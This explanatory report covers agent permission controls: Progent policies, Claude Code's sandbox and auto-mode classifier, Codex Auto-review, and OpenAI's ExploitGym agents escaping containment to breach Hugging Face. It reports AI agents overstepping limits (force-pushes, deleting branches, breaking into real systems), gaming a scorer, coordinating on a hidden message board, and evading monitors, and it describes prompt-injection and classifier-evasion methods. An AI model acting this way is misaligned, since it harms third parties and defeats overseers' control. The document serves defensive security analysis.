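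Progent also doesn't record where an argument came from, whereas CaMeL would tag the account number as coming from the bill. Narisetty and colleagues suggest adding such a record to checks like Progent's, but they note that software that has access only to tool calls and their results can't track how the model turned untrusted text into an argument.

If the finance department keeps a list of approved suppliers and their account numbers, the policy can take the recipient from that list instead of from the request or the invoice. Changing the account number on an invoice would then not redirect the payment. The organisation still has to decide who may add suppliers, and the agent must not be able to edit the list.

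*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also finds that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete handwritten policies, and warns that hostile text in a tool's result may cause a policy update to relax the restrictions. The approval step prevents this only if the person approving can recognise a bad expansion of permissions.

### How errors come to light

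Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning about fail-safe defaults implies that users will complain about a rule that is too strict but may not notice one that is too loose. Progent's solver doesn't find loose rules, because it compares a new policy with the old one and can't check whether the old one was right.

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) examines how well tests find errors in another system, a gate that checks commands on a Linux computer. The gate receives a structured description of each action, including the files it affects and where they are. It then allows the action, refuses it or sends it for review. Because the decision depends on the action and not the intention behind it, the correct decision for a given policy can be written down in advance. The gate's decisions were correct in all 61 cases in a fixed table.

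Jing then used mutation testing, which introduces faults on purpose, to check whether the tests would catch errors in the gate. The table and some additional tests caught 46 of 50 faults. Three of the four missed faults exposed gaps in the test cases, so the gate's perfect score on the table did not rule out errors. For example, no case would have failed if the gate's list of privileged commands lacked `su`, which lets someone act as another user. Whether the tests caught the fourth fault depended on which files were on the test machine.

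The finance department could test its payment rules in the same way. If somebody raises the £500 limit to £5,000 and the only tests are the £180 payment to Northfield and the payment to a stranger, both still pass. The department would then know that no test covers the limit, and could add a £501 payment that Progent must refuse.

Relaxing one rule can also expose an error elsewhere. Jing's gate had a rule that sent every action without an identified file for review. Nobody had noticed that the rule also caught cases where the gate had failed to identify the file. When Jing relaxed it, one case that had gone to review was allowed instead. Someone approving an expansion in Progent could miss a similar effect if they look only at the changed line.

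Jing's study has a single author and is awaiting publication. It tests one gate, which can't detect effects outside the file system, such as a bank payment. Its method of finding errors should apply to other policies more readily than its scores.

One of Jing's own tests could never fail. It compared each command with a separate declaration of the files the command was supposed to affect, but the declarations had come from the commands themselves, so they always matched. A payment policy has the same defect if it takes the allowed recipient from an invoice that an attacker has altered. The rule and the payment both contain the attacker's account number, so the check passes.

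## Claude Code: approval prompts, sandboxes and an automatic reviewer

Progent can ask a person to approve each change that would widen a policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve almost every command and file edit. It runs on a programmer's computer, often with the programmer's credentials, so one approved command can delete a database or publish private code. Anthropic has since added a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that commands can reach, and "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

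### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code reads files freely but stops before most edits and commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) lists a few exceptions, such as `echo` and `cat`, which print text. For anything else, the harness shows the user the proposed action and waits for an answer. If an injected instruction leads the agent to propose such a command, the command can't run until the user approves it. The user may also know things that aren't written into any rule, such as which of two databases holds live customer records.

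The weakness of this arrangement is that it produces many prompts, and people who must approve many requests tend to stop examining them. This is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It contrasts the 97 per cent approval rate with users' responses to the plans Claude presents before starting work. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, so they evidently read them. But a programmer may reject a plan because its design is poor, so the comparison doesn't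 show how many dangerous commands the same programmer approves.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts have stopped working for many people. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that begins with `python` or `node`. Both programs run code, so these rules let the agent run anything it can write in Python or JavaScript. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses almost all prompts, so the user's judgement provides almost no protection in those sessions.

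OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff who use Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

### An "Always" permission in Meta's Muse

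A person who chooses "don't ask again" approves future actions without knowing what they will be. In September 2026, for example, the technology reviewer Matt Robb was using Meta's Muse agent to sell a keyboard. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that Muse accepted a $600 offer and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb later realised he had set a permission to "Always", and said he had thought Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer.

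Meta replied that Muse had not breached its privacy controls, and promised to make the permission prompt clearer. If the stored permission covered offers and messages, the software applied it correctly, but Robb had agreed to something narrower. Better enforcement would not have helped him, because there was no attacker and no rule was broken.

Meta had announced other safeguards for Muse that month, including a dedicated virtual machine and a separate system, Sentinel, that controls the agent's internet access. If the agent was allowed to use the site where the keyboard was listed, neither could distinguish a sale Robb wanted from one he would have refused. A narrower permission could have done so. For example, the prompt could have let Muse answer buyers' questions but required a new approval for each sale and each disclosure of an address.

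### Why a sandbox must restrict both files and network

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts by setting in advance what commands can reach. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code in October 2025. Commands can read and write in the project's directory but can't change files outside it, and they can connect only to approved internet domains. The user can adjust both limits. Commands that stay within them run without a prompt, and the user is notified of any attempt to exceed them. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent.

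The operating system enforces the limits, using bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, so the limits also apply to any program that a command starts. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the script has no more access than the agent's own command. Network traffic can leave the sandbox only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination and asks the user about new domains.

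Anthropic argues that file and network restrictions don't work without each other. Suppose an attacker has taken control of the agent through prompt injection. If the sandbox restricted only files, the agent could send the attacker anything it could read, including secrets stored in the project. If the sandbox restricted only the network, the agent could change files outside the project. For instance, it might alter a script that the user later runs outside the sandbox, where the script would have network access.

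Anthropic also overstates the sandbox's protection when it claims that a successful injection is fully isolated. The agent can still send data to an approved domain or damage the project's files, though the user may be able to restore them from a version history. EchoLeak showed that an approved service can defeat a list of permitted domains if it forwards requests elsewhere. A project that needs many outside services will have a long list. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and some work requires access that breaks the isolation.

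The version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers also keeps the real GitHub token outside the sandbox. The sandbox contains only a limited credential for a proxy that handles git, the system programmers use to store and share versions of code. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks the request, including whether it goes to the configured branch (a separate line of work in a project), and attaches the real token only if the request passes. An agent searching its own files, as the one at PocketOS did, would not find that token.

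### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is for work that a sandbox would block, and for users who would otherwise turn off approval prompts. When Claude requests an action, fixed rules determine whether a second model must review it. This model, called the classifier, allows or blocks the action.

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without review, as do actions that match the user's own narrow "allow" rules. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, including the `python` rules, because the classifier would otherwise never receive the most dangerous commands.
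- Edits to files inside the project also run without review, since the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
- Most other actions go to the classifier. These include shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and the creation of further agents to do part of the work.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it decides whether to block an action with a one-word answer, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run at once. If the answer is to block, the same model reviews the same material again, this time instructed to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Review stays fast because the model reasons at length only about the few actions that look suspicious.

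The second stage has to assess cases like this one, which Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and Claude listed the branches on the shared server, chose those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Under auto mode's rules, the classifier should block that command because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Claude then receives the refusal with a reason, and can propose something safer or ask the user which branches to delete.

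Anthropic writes most of the classifier's instructions. The classifier must judge a command by what it would do, so a script that assembles a delete command counts as a deletion. It must also treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. An organisation can edit which domains and services it trusts, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. The default list has more than twenty blocking rules, which cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security settings, using credentials the agent happened to find, and skipping reviews on shared systems. One rule forbids the agent from changing its own permission settings.

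If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running without one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also denies an action if the review fails to produce a verdict, for example because a server times out. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

### Why the classifier doesn't receive the agent's reasoning

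The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the tool results and what the agent wrote about its own actions.

Anthropic removes the agent's text from the reviewer's input so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. An agent trying to finish a task might write that the user had already approved a deletion, and the reviewer might then wrongly allow it. Anthropic also removes tool results, because a web page that takes control of the agent may contain text meant for the reviewer too. If such a page makes the agent try to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer can refuse because nothing in the user's messages asks for it.

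In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of real over-eager actions when it also received the agent's text and the tool results. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly requested.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent asks the server to cancel job abc123, the omission prevents the classifier from telling whether the agent found that ID in a reliable list or guessed it. CaMeL's tags record this kind of information. Anthropic has since restored some context by having Claude Code supply facts about the surroundings, which is safer than passing on the agent's account of them. For instance, Claude Code gives the classifier the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. Before a push (an upload of code), it indicates whether the destination is public or private.

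Before the agent receives a tool result, a separate filter scans it for injected instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. An attack has to get past this filter and get the agent to make a tool call that the classifier accepts.

When one agent delegates work to another, the classifier checks the instruction, which the second agent would otherwise treat as a user's request. The planted text spread this way in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test of CaMeL. The classifier checks the second agent's actions again when the results come back, but by then it can only attach a warning.

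### The March 2026 tests

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tests used ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and invented attempts to exfiltrate data.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
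| Real over-eager actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data thefts missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable but less safe. The first stage flagged about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls, and the second stage's careful reasoning cleared all but about 40. It also cleared some of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, which raised the share of over-eager actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

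Even a 0.4 per cent rate of needless blocks affects long sessions. If the risk is independent for each call, a session with 100 calls has about a one-in-three chance of at least one needless block. This is tolerable in auto mode because the agent usually finds another way to continue.

The 17 per cent is about nine of the 52 actions in the sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

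In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project), and the classifier accepted this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the work. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode is a large improvement for people who would otherwise bypass prompts, but arguably worse for people who check each action carefully.

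### The study of 1,053 testers

A later Anthropic study, published in August 2026, examined how many users check permission prompts carefully. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

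The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
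| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both the classifier and the person had to approve each command, they would together have stopped

137 + 800 + 6 = 943,

or 89.6 per cent. The person therefore raises the block rate by about half a percentage point, in return for answering every prompt. Nor did people do well where the classifier failed. They refused 13.6 per cent of all the commands but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed, which is 5 per cent. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too.

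The study also gives direct evidence of fatigue. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout. Fatigue explains only part of the difference between testers and auto mode, because testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers had less reason to refuse a harmful command than a programmer at work would have, because the code and data were not theirs and a deletion would not have hurt them. They also knew less than someone who had built the system, who would know which server is live and which folder has no backup. A careful owner might therefore catch far more than 13.6 per cent. An owner might also do worse, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and had not spent months clicking "approve" in the same program. The study supports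 replacing an inattentive reviewer with auto mode, but it does not show how auto mode compares with an engineer who reads every command before it reaches a live database.

The 89 per cent figure also depends on which commands were tested. They were clearly dangerous, whereas the hard cases in March depended on what the user had meant. The study also didn't measure how many safe commands each side would have blocked. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

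Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual prompts may have been doing riskier work, so the gap may not be due to auto mode.

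### Tests with attackers

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test models against indirect prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had no access to beforehand, ten times each against several models. In auto mode, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded when Codex's automatic reviewer was on and 19.03 per cent when Codex had full access.

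Auto mode contributed little to Claude's result, which came mainly from the models' own resistance to attack. With prompts bypassed and no reviewer, attacks on the same generation of Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, or about two in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced every scenario. That left the classifier almost nothing to prevent. The effect of a reviewer was clearer in Codex, where it cut successful attacks by more than two thirds.

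The scenarios were also fixed in advance, and Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against auto mode. Nasr and colleagues' results for other defences give good reason to expect that attacks designed against auto mode would succeed more often. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that Johann Rehberger, a respected prompt injection researcher, had found an attack that he said worked 80 per cent of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's own attempts to stop the harmful code. The 80 per cent is Rehberger's own figure for one attack, but it is enough to show that the result of zero in 720 doesn't hold for attacks in general.

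Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier more directly in a two-week pilot. It inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and measured how many the classifier missed. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, with recommendations, and withheld others for a second test. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught.

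The rates come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work but gives no rates, and neither company says whether Anthropic paid for it. Apollo hopes to run such campaigns for other developers, so it has an interest in their success. The paper identifies difficulties that no single fix will remove. A reviewer that steps in as soon as the agent writes risky code blocks much that would never have done harm, but waiting until the code runs leaves it fewer chances to act. More context helps a reviewer understand an action, but also gives injected text more ways to reach the reviewer.

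### How Codex differs

Codex uses its automatic reviewer, Auto-review, only when the agent asks to do something its sandbox doesn't allow. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that by default the agent has no network access and, on a user's own computer, the operating system typically confines it to the current project. The agent must ask before doing anything outside those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature changes who answers these requests but not the sandbox's limits.

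Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

In Claude Code, the sandbox and auto mode are separate features that users can combine. Without the sandbox, a harmful command that the classifier wrongly approves can reach everything the user's account can. In Codex, an action that runs inside the sandbox can't reach the network or other projects, even if its purpose is harmful. But Auto-review doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, so it can't stop the agent from wrecking the project it is working on. Claude Code's classifier reviews most shell commands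 within the project, but not ordinary file edits.

OpenAI's published test results look somewhat better than Anthropic's, but they can't be used to rank the two products, because OpenAI tested artificial cases and Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate comes from real ones. OpenAI's Auto-review caught 90.3 per cent of over-eager actions and 99.3 per cent of prompt injections in the main categories tested. When OpenAI included injections aimed at deleting or altering data, the catch rate for injections fell to 90.2 per cent, partly because the reviewer judged some of the actions too minor to block.

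Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and OpenAI doesn't expect such a system ever to offer deterministic guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to contain a model that hides its intentions, since the model could make a harmful request look harmless or stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI therefore requires its own staff to use the sandbox and adds a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

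### Whether a model should make access decisions

Some security specialists object to any design in which a model decides what an agent may do. OWASP, a non-profit known for its guidance on web security, publishes a catalogue of testable requirements called the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. According to Jing's summary, one requirement in version 1.0 is that application logic or a policy engine, never the model, must enforce access decisions. The same chapter also calls for human approval of high-impact actions, according to Beard's summary, *OWASP AISVS 1.0*. On a strict reading, auto mode conflicts with both requirements.

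The objection goes back to Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify a reference monitor completely, which nobody can do with a language model. An auditor can read a fixed rule, but can't reliably predict how a model's answer will change with the wording of a request.

Jing's study offers some evidence for the objection. When the software that runs commands consulted Jing's fixed gate, the number of test commands that caused a forbidden effect fell from 25 to none, and the gate blocked none of the harmless ones. Jing also gave the gate's test cases to three models through a third-party service. Of 99 cases that the gate refuses, the models would have run 4.0, 24.2 and 52.5 per cent immediately, and would have referred many of the others to a person. These percentages are weak evidence about Anthropic's classifier, because the service supplied no proof of which models had replied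 and Jing did not test auto mode. The more relevant finding is that the models were sensitive to wording, since some of their answers changed when cases were rewritten for a different operating system.

Anthropic argues that the realistic alternative to auto mode's classifier is often no review at all, because many users approve prompts by habit, write rules that permit any code or turn the prompts off. It also argues that a reviewer has to understand the situation, because pushing the same code can be routine or a leak depending on where it is going. In an incident at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch between the request and the role. A fixed rule against assigning that role could also have caught it, but only if somebody had thought to write the rule beforehand.

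Independent evidence supports the claim that fixed rules leave much uncovered. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that programmers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads as text. An automated estimate found that Claude Code's built-in controls could cover 16.6 per cent of these rules, and a check against human labels suggested that the true share is much lower. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns do not inspect. Unless a model or another tool checks the contents, such a rule is only an instruction, like Lemkin's freeze at Replit.

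The disagreement narrows once the two kinds of control work together. Let *F* be the set of actions that fixed limits allow, such as rules that forbid a command and the scope of the agent's credentials. Let *C* be the set that the classifier allows, including those it doesn't review. If nothing the classifier decides can lift the fixed limits, the agent can take only the actions in

*F* ∩ *C*.

A mistake by the classifier then matters only within *F*. At PocketOS, for example, a token limited to the test system would have kept the live database out of *F*. Used this way, the classifier adds restrictions to a system that would satisfy OWASP's requirement without it. The requirement still applies when a model approves an action that fixed rules would have sent to a person, as Codex's reviewer does whenever it lets a command out of the sandbox.

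Claude Code supports the combination. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* states that rules that deny an action or require a prompt take effect before the classifier. The deny rules apply even when the user bypasses prompts. A company could forbid its agents to run deployment commands, require a person's approval for changes to user accounts, confine the rest to a sandbox and leave only the remaining judgements to the classifier. Because of the uncertainty about auto mode, Willison similarly wants to run agents without any access to harmful tools and data.

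Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for health data. Anthropic warns in the documentation that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. It can't be turned on by a project's own settings files, so downloading a stranger's code doesn't let that stranger choose how the agent's actions are reviewed.

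## OpenAI and Hugging Face: agents leave a test environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the automatic reviewer, the safety instructions and the filters against dangerous requests that it uses in its products. Containing them therefore depended on the test environment's permissions and on the people and tools monitoring it.

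OpenAI published the fullest account, a technical report, on 26 August. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find a flaw in a program and build a working attack on it. The agents that took part in the break-in ran on one of two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents.

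### The environment OpenAI intended

Each run had its own container, an isolated workspace with a command line and programming tools. OpenAI controlled each container's network access separately and gave the ExploitGym containers no direct access to the internet.

Agents still needed packages, the ready-made software that programmers normally download from public sites. OpenAI therefore ran its own package server, using JFrog's Artifactory. The server fetched packages from outside and kept copies, so the containers never had to contact the public sites. Some other research workloads could also read web pages through a cache with central rules, but OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the package server was its hacking tests' only network access.

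Each choice depended on an assumption. Separate containers keep runs apart only if the runs share nothing they can change, but they all shared the package server. Blocking direct internet access works only if no indirect route exists, and the server had to reach the internet to do its job. Relying on one server assumed that its software was secure against its users. In most companies those users are programmers who want a package, but here they were models instructed to break software.

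The second assumption can be drawn as a path. If an arrow means that one system can get another to fetch or send something for it, OpenAI had removed the arrow from the container to the internet but left

container → package server → internet.

OpenAI intended only packages to travel along this path. Flaws in the server let agents send other traffic through it, which made the server a confused deputy with network access that the agents lacked. A container is cut off from the internet only if no direct or indirect path leads there, so a check of its isolation has to cover every service it can reach.

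### One credential for many workloads

By design, many research workloads shared one credential for the package server. Agents could leave files on the server as well as read them, although the timeline in OpenAI's report calls the credential a "reader" one. Sharing it may have looked harmless because the server mostly held public software.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own. The notes grew into a message board where agents in supposedly isolated runs exchanged requests and information. The agents didn't exploit a vulnerability to build it, because the credential already allowed everything they did.

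Sharing the credential also made the agents harder to tell apart, because a server that identifies users only by credential records all their notes under the same name. OpenAI had designed its network controls to address several risks, including poor attribution of what a model did. With a shared credential, cutting off one misbehaving run also means replacing the credential for all of them. In late June, agents used a flaw in the server to give the shared credential administrator access.

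A separate credential for each run, valid only until the run ended, would have fixed the attribution and made it easy to cut off a single agent, but it would not by itself have prevented the message board. On 8 July, after OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads, agents built a second board using folder names on the server as messages. They needed only the ability to create something that other runs could see. Preventing this would have required a server that containers could read from but not write to, or a separate copy of the server for each run.

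### Warnings and decisions

The first known attempt to leave the test environment came on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The agent tried to reach the files through the package server and failed. By 26 May, other agents had reached the internet through that server, with help from the message board.

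The table shows when people or monitoring tools at OpenAI noticed something, and what the company then did.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | No action reported |
| 27 June | A tool flagged scanning of the research network; responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
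| 5 July | After the package server failed, responders found that agents had administrator control of it | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | A rebuilt server was running, with the known weak points blocked | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual activity by accounts on the package server | Began stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym completely |

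Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents reached a public website again. They then found a different flaw in the rebuilt server and used it to reach the internet at will.

### The intrusion and its attribution

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. From 11 July, agents combined credentials like these with flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets to run their own code on 41 of its production machines. They took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrative access to several of the company's computing clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with its public models, datasets and apps.

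OpenAI asked two outside groups to study how the agents had behaved: METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the groups counted 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages on the board, and that 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, wrote to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders sent Hugging Face the credentials they had found in the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Hugging Face also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its part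 on 21 July.

### Technical failures and failures to stop

The technical failures are fairly clear. Runs that OpenAI meant to isolate could write to a shared server, which had a route to the internet and ran software with previously unknown flaws. OpenAI could hardly have patched those flaws in advance, but it could have limited what an attacker would gain from them.

Detection was poor, but a tool did raise an alert on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator control of the package server. Responders correctly linked the alert to ExploitGym, the message board and attempts to move through the network. The run continued anyway, and the agents kept control of the server for another eight days, until their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI showed on 5 July that it could shut a service down within hours, but it decided to do so only after the outage.

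The on-call staff's reasons for letting the run continue are unknown. Scanning a network is normal behaviour for a model in a hacking test, so they may have thought the alert showed the test working. They may also have lacked the authority to stop the run, or feared spoiling an expensive experiment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes none of the employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether responders need better training, a clearer rule or more authority to stop a run.

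The restart on 7 July was a separate failure. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't then know about the message board or understand its significance. An internal team had seen the board in May and responders had seen it again in June, but the information hadn't reached the leaders. They could therefore treat the problem as a faulty server, for which the repair was sensible, but the repair didn't change the agents' habits. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board and the internet route existed, and its agents looked for both again on the rebuilt server.

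Stopping the run on 27 June would therefore have helped only if someone had then investigated why agents in separate containers were talking to each other, and OpenAI had not simply restarted the run on the same terms. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count several missed chances from late May onwards. In Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

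### What drove the agents

OpenAI looked for patterns in which agents joined the message board. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, and ExploitGym's creators had suspected that some tasks were impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from those 198. An unsolved task was thus about

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

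Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. The two findings are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task keeps working longer and so has more time to explore its surroundings. Either way, an agent that could report a task as unsolvable and finish would have had less reason to explore. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion to the technical report, includes the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its analysis of causes.

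Training had probably made the agents more likely to look for ways around access restrictions. In one earlier exercise, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded for a correct answer. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

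Accounts of what the agents wanted from Hugging Face differ. Hugging Face's detailed timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), explains the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test, and OpenAI at first wrote that the agents were after the solutions. METR and Redwood, who read transcripts from about 1,300 agents, told Forlini that the agents could already produce an answer to any task within hours of meeting on the board, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get the automatic scorer to accept their answers as earned. The transcripts are better evidence than Hugging Face's inference from its own logs, though OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

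After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. The report attributes the drop to ChatGPT's settings in one passage and to Codex's in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary. It does not give the original rate or the number of runs. Still, the result suggests that the models' behaviour depended heavily on the conditions OpenAI chose for the test.

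Relying on those settings for containment would be a mistake. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have remained. One was enough in July, when hundreds of other agents used its discovery from the message board. OpenAI also can't measure a model's full hacking ability with every safeguard switched on. Some tests exist to find out what a model can do when it is trying to get out, so the environment has to be able to hold such a model.

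### One event, two descriptions

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* observes that the two companies' disclosures described the same intrusion from opposite sides. For OpenAI, it was an unauthorised action, because the agents had permission to attack the programs in their tasks and went beyond it without any outsider steering them. In Ji and colleagues' terms, breaking into Hugging Face was not in the set of actions the task required.

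For Hugging Face, this was an outside attack in which someone used exposed credentials and software flaws to take internal data. The company reported the intrusion to the police and told users to replace their access tokens. It knew from the pattern of activity that AI agents were involved, but assumed the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

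The first repairs Hugging Face had to make were largely the same whether the intruder was described as a thief or as an agent cheating on a test. It closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The attack had run over a weekend, and Hugging Face also arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face could not stop the agents at their source. Only OpenAI could end the runs, and it didn't know that the agents were attacking anyone. An operator that tests dangerous agents should therefore give outsiders a way to find out whose agents they are dealing with, and a contact who can act. The later Australian disclosure about the Medicare portal also concerns an agent on another organisation's system.

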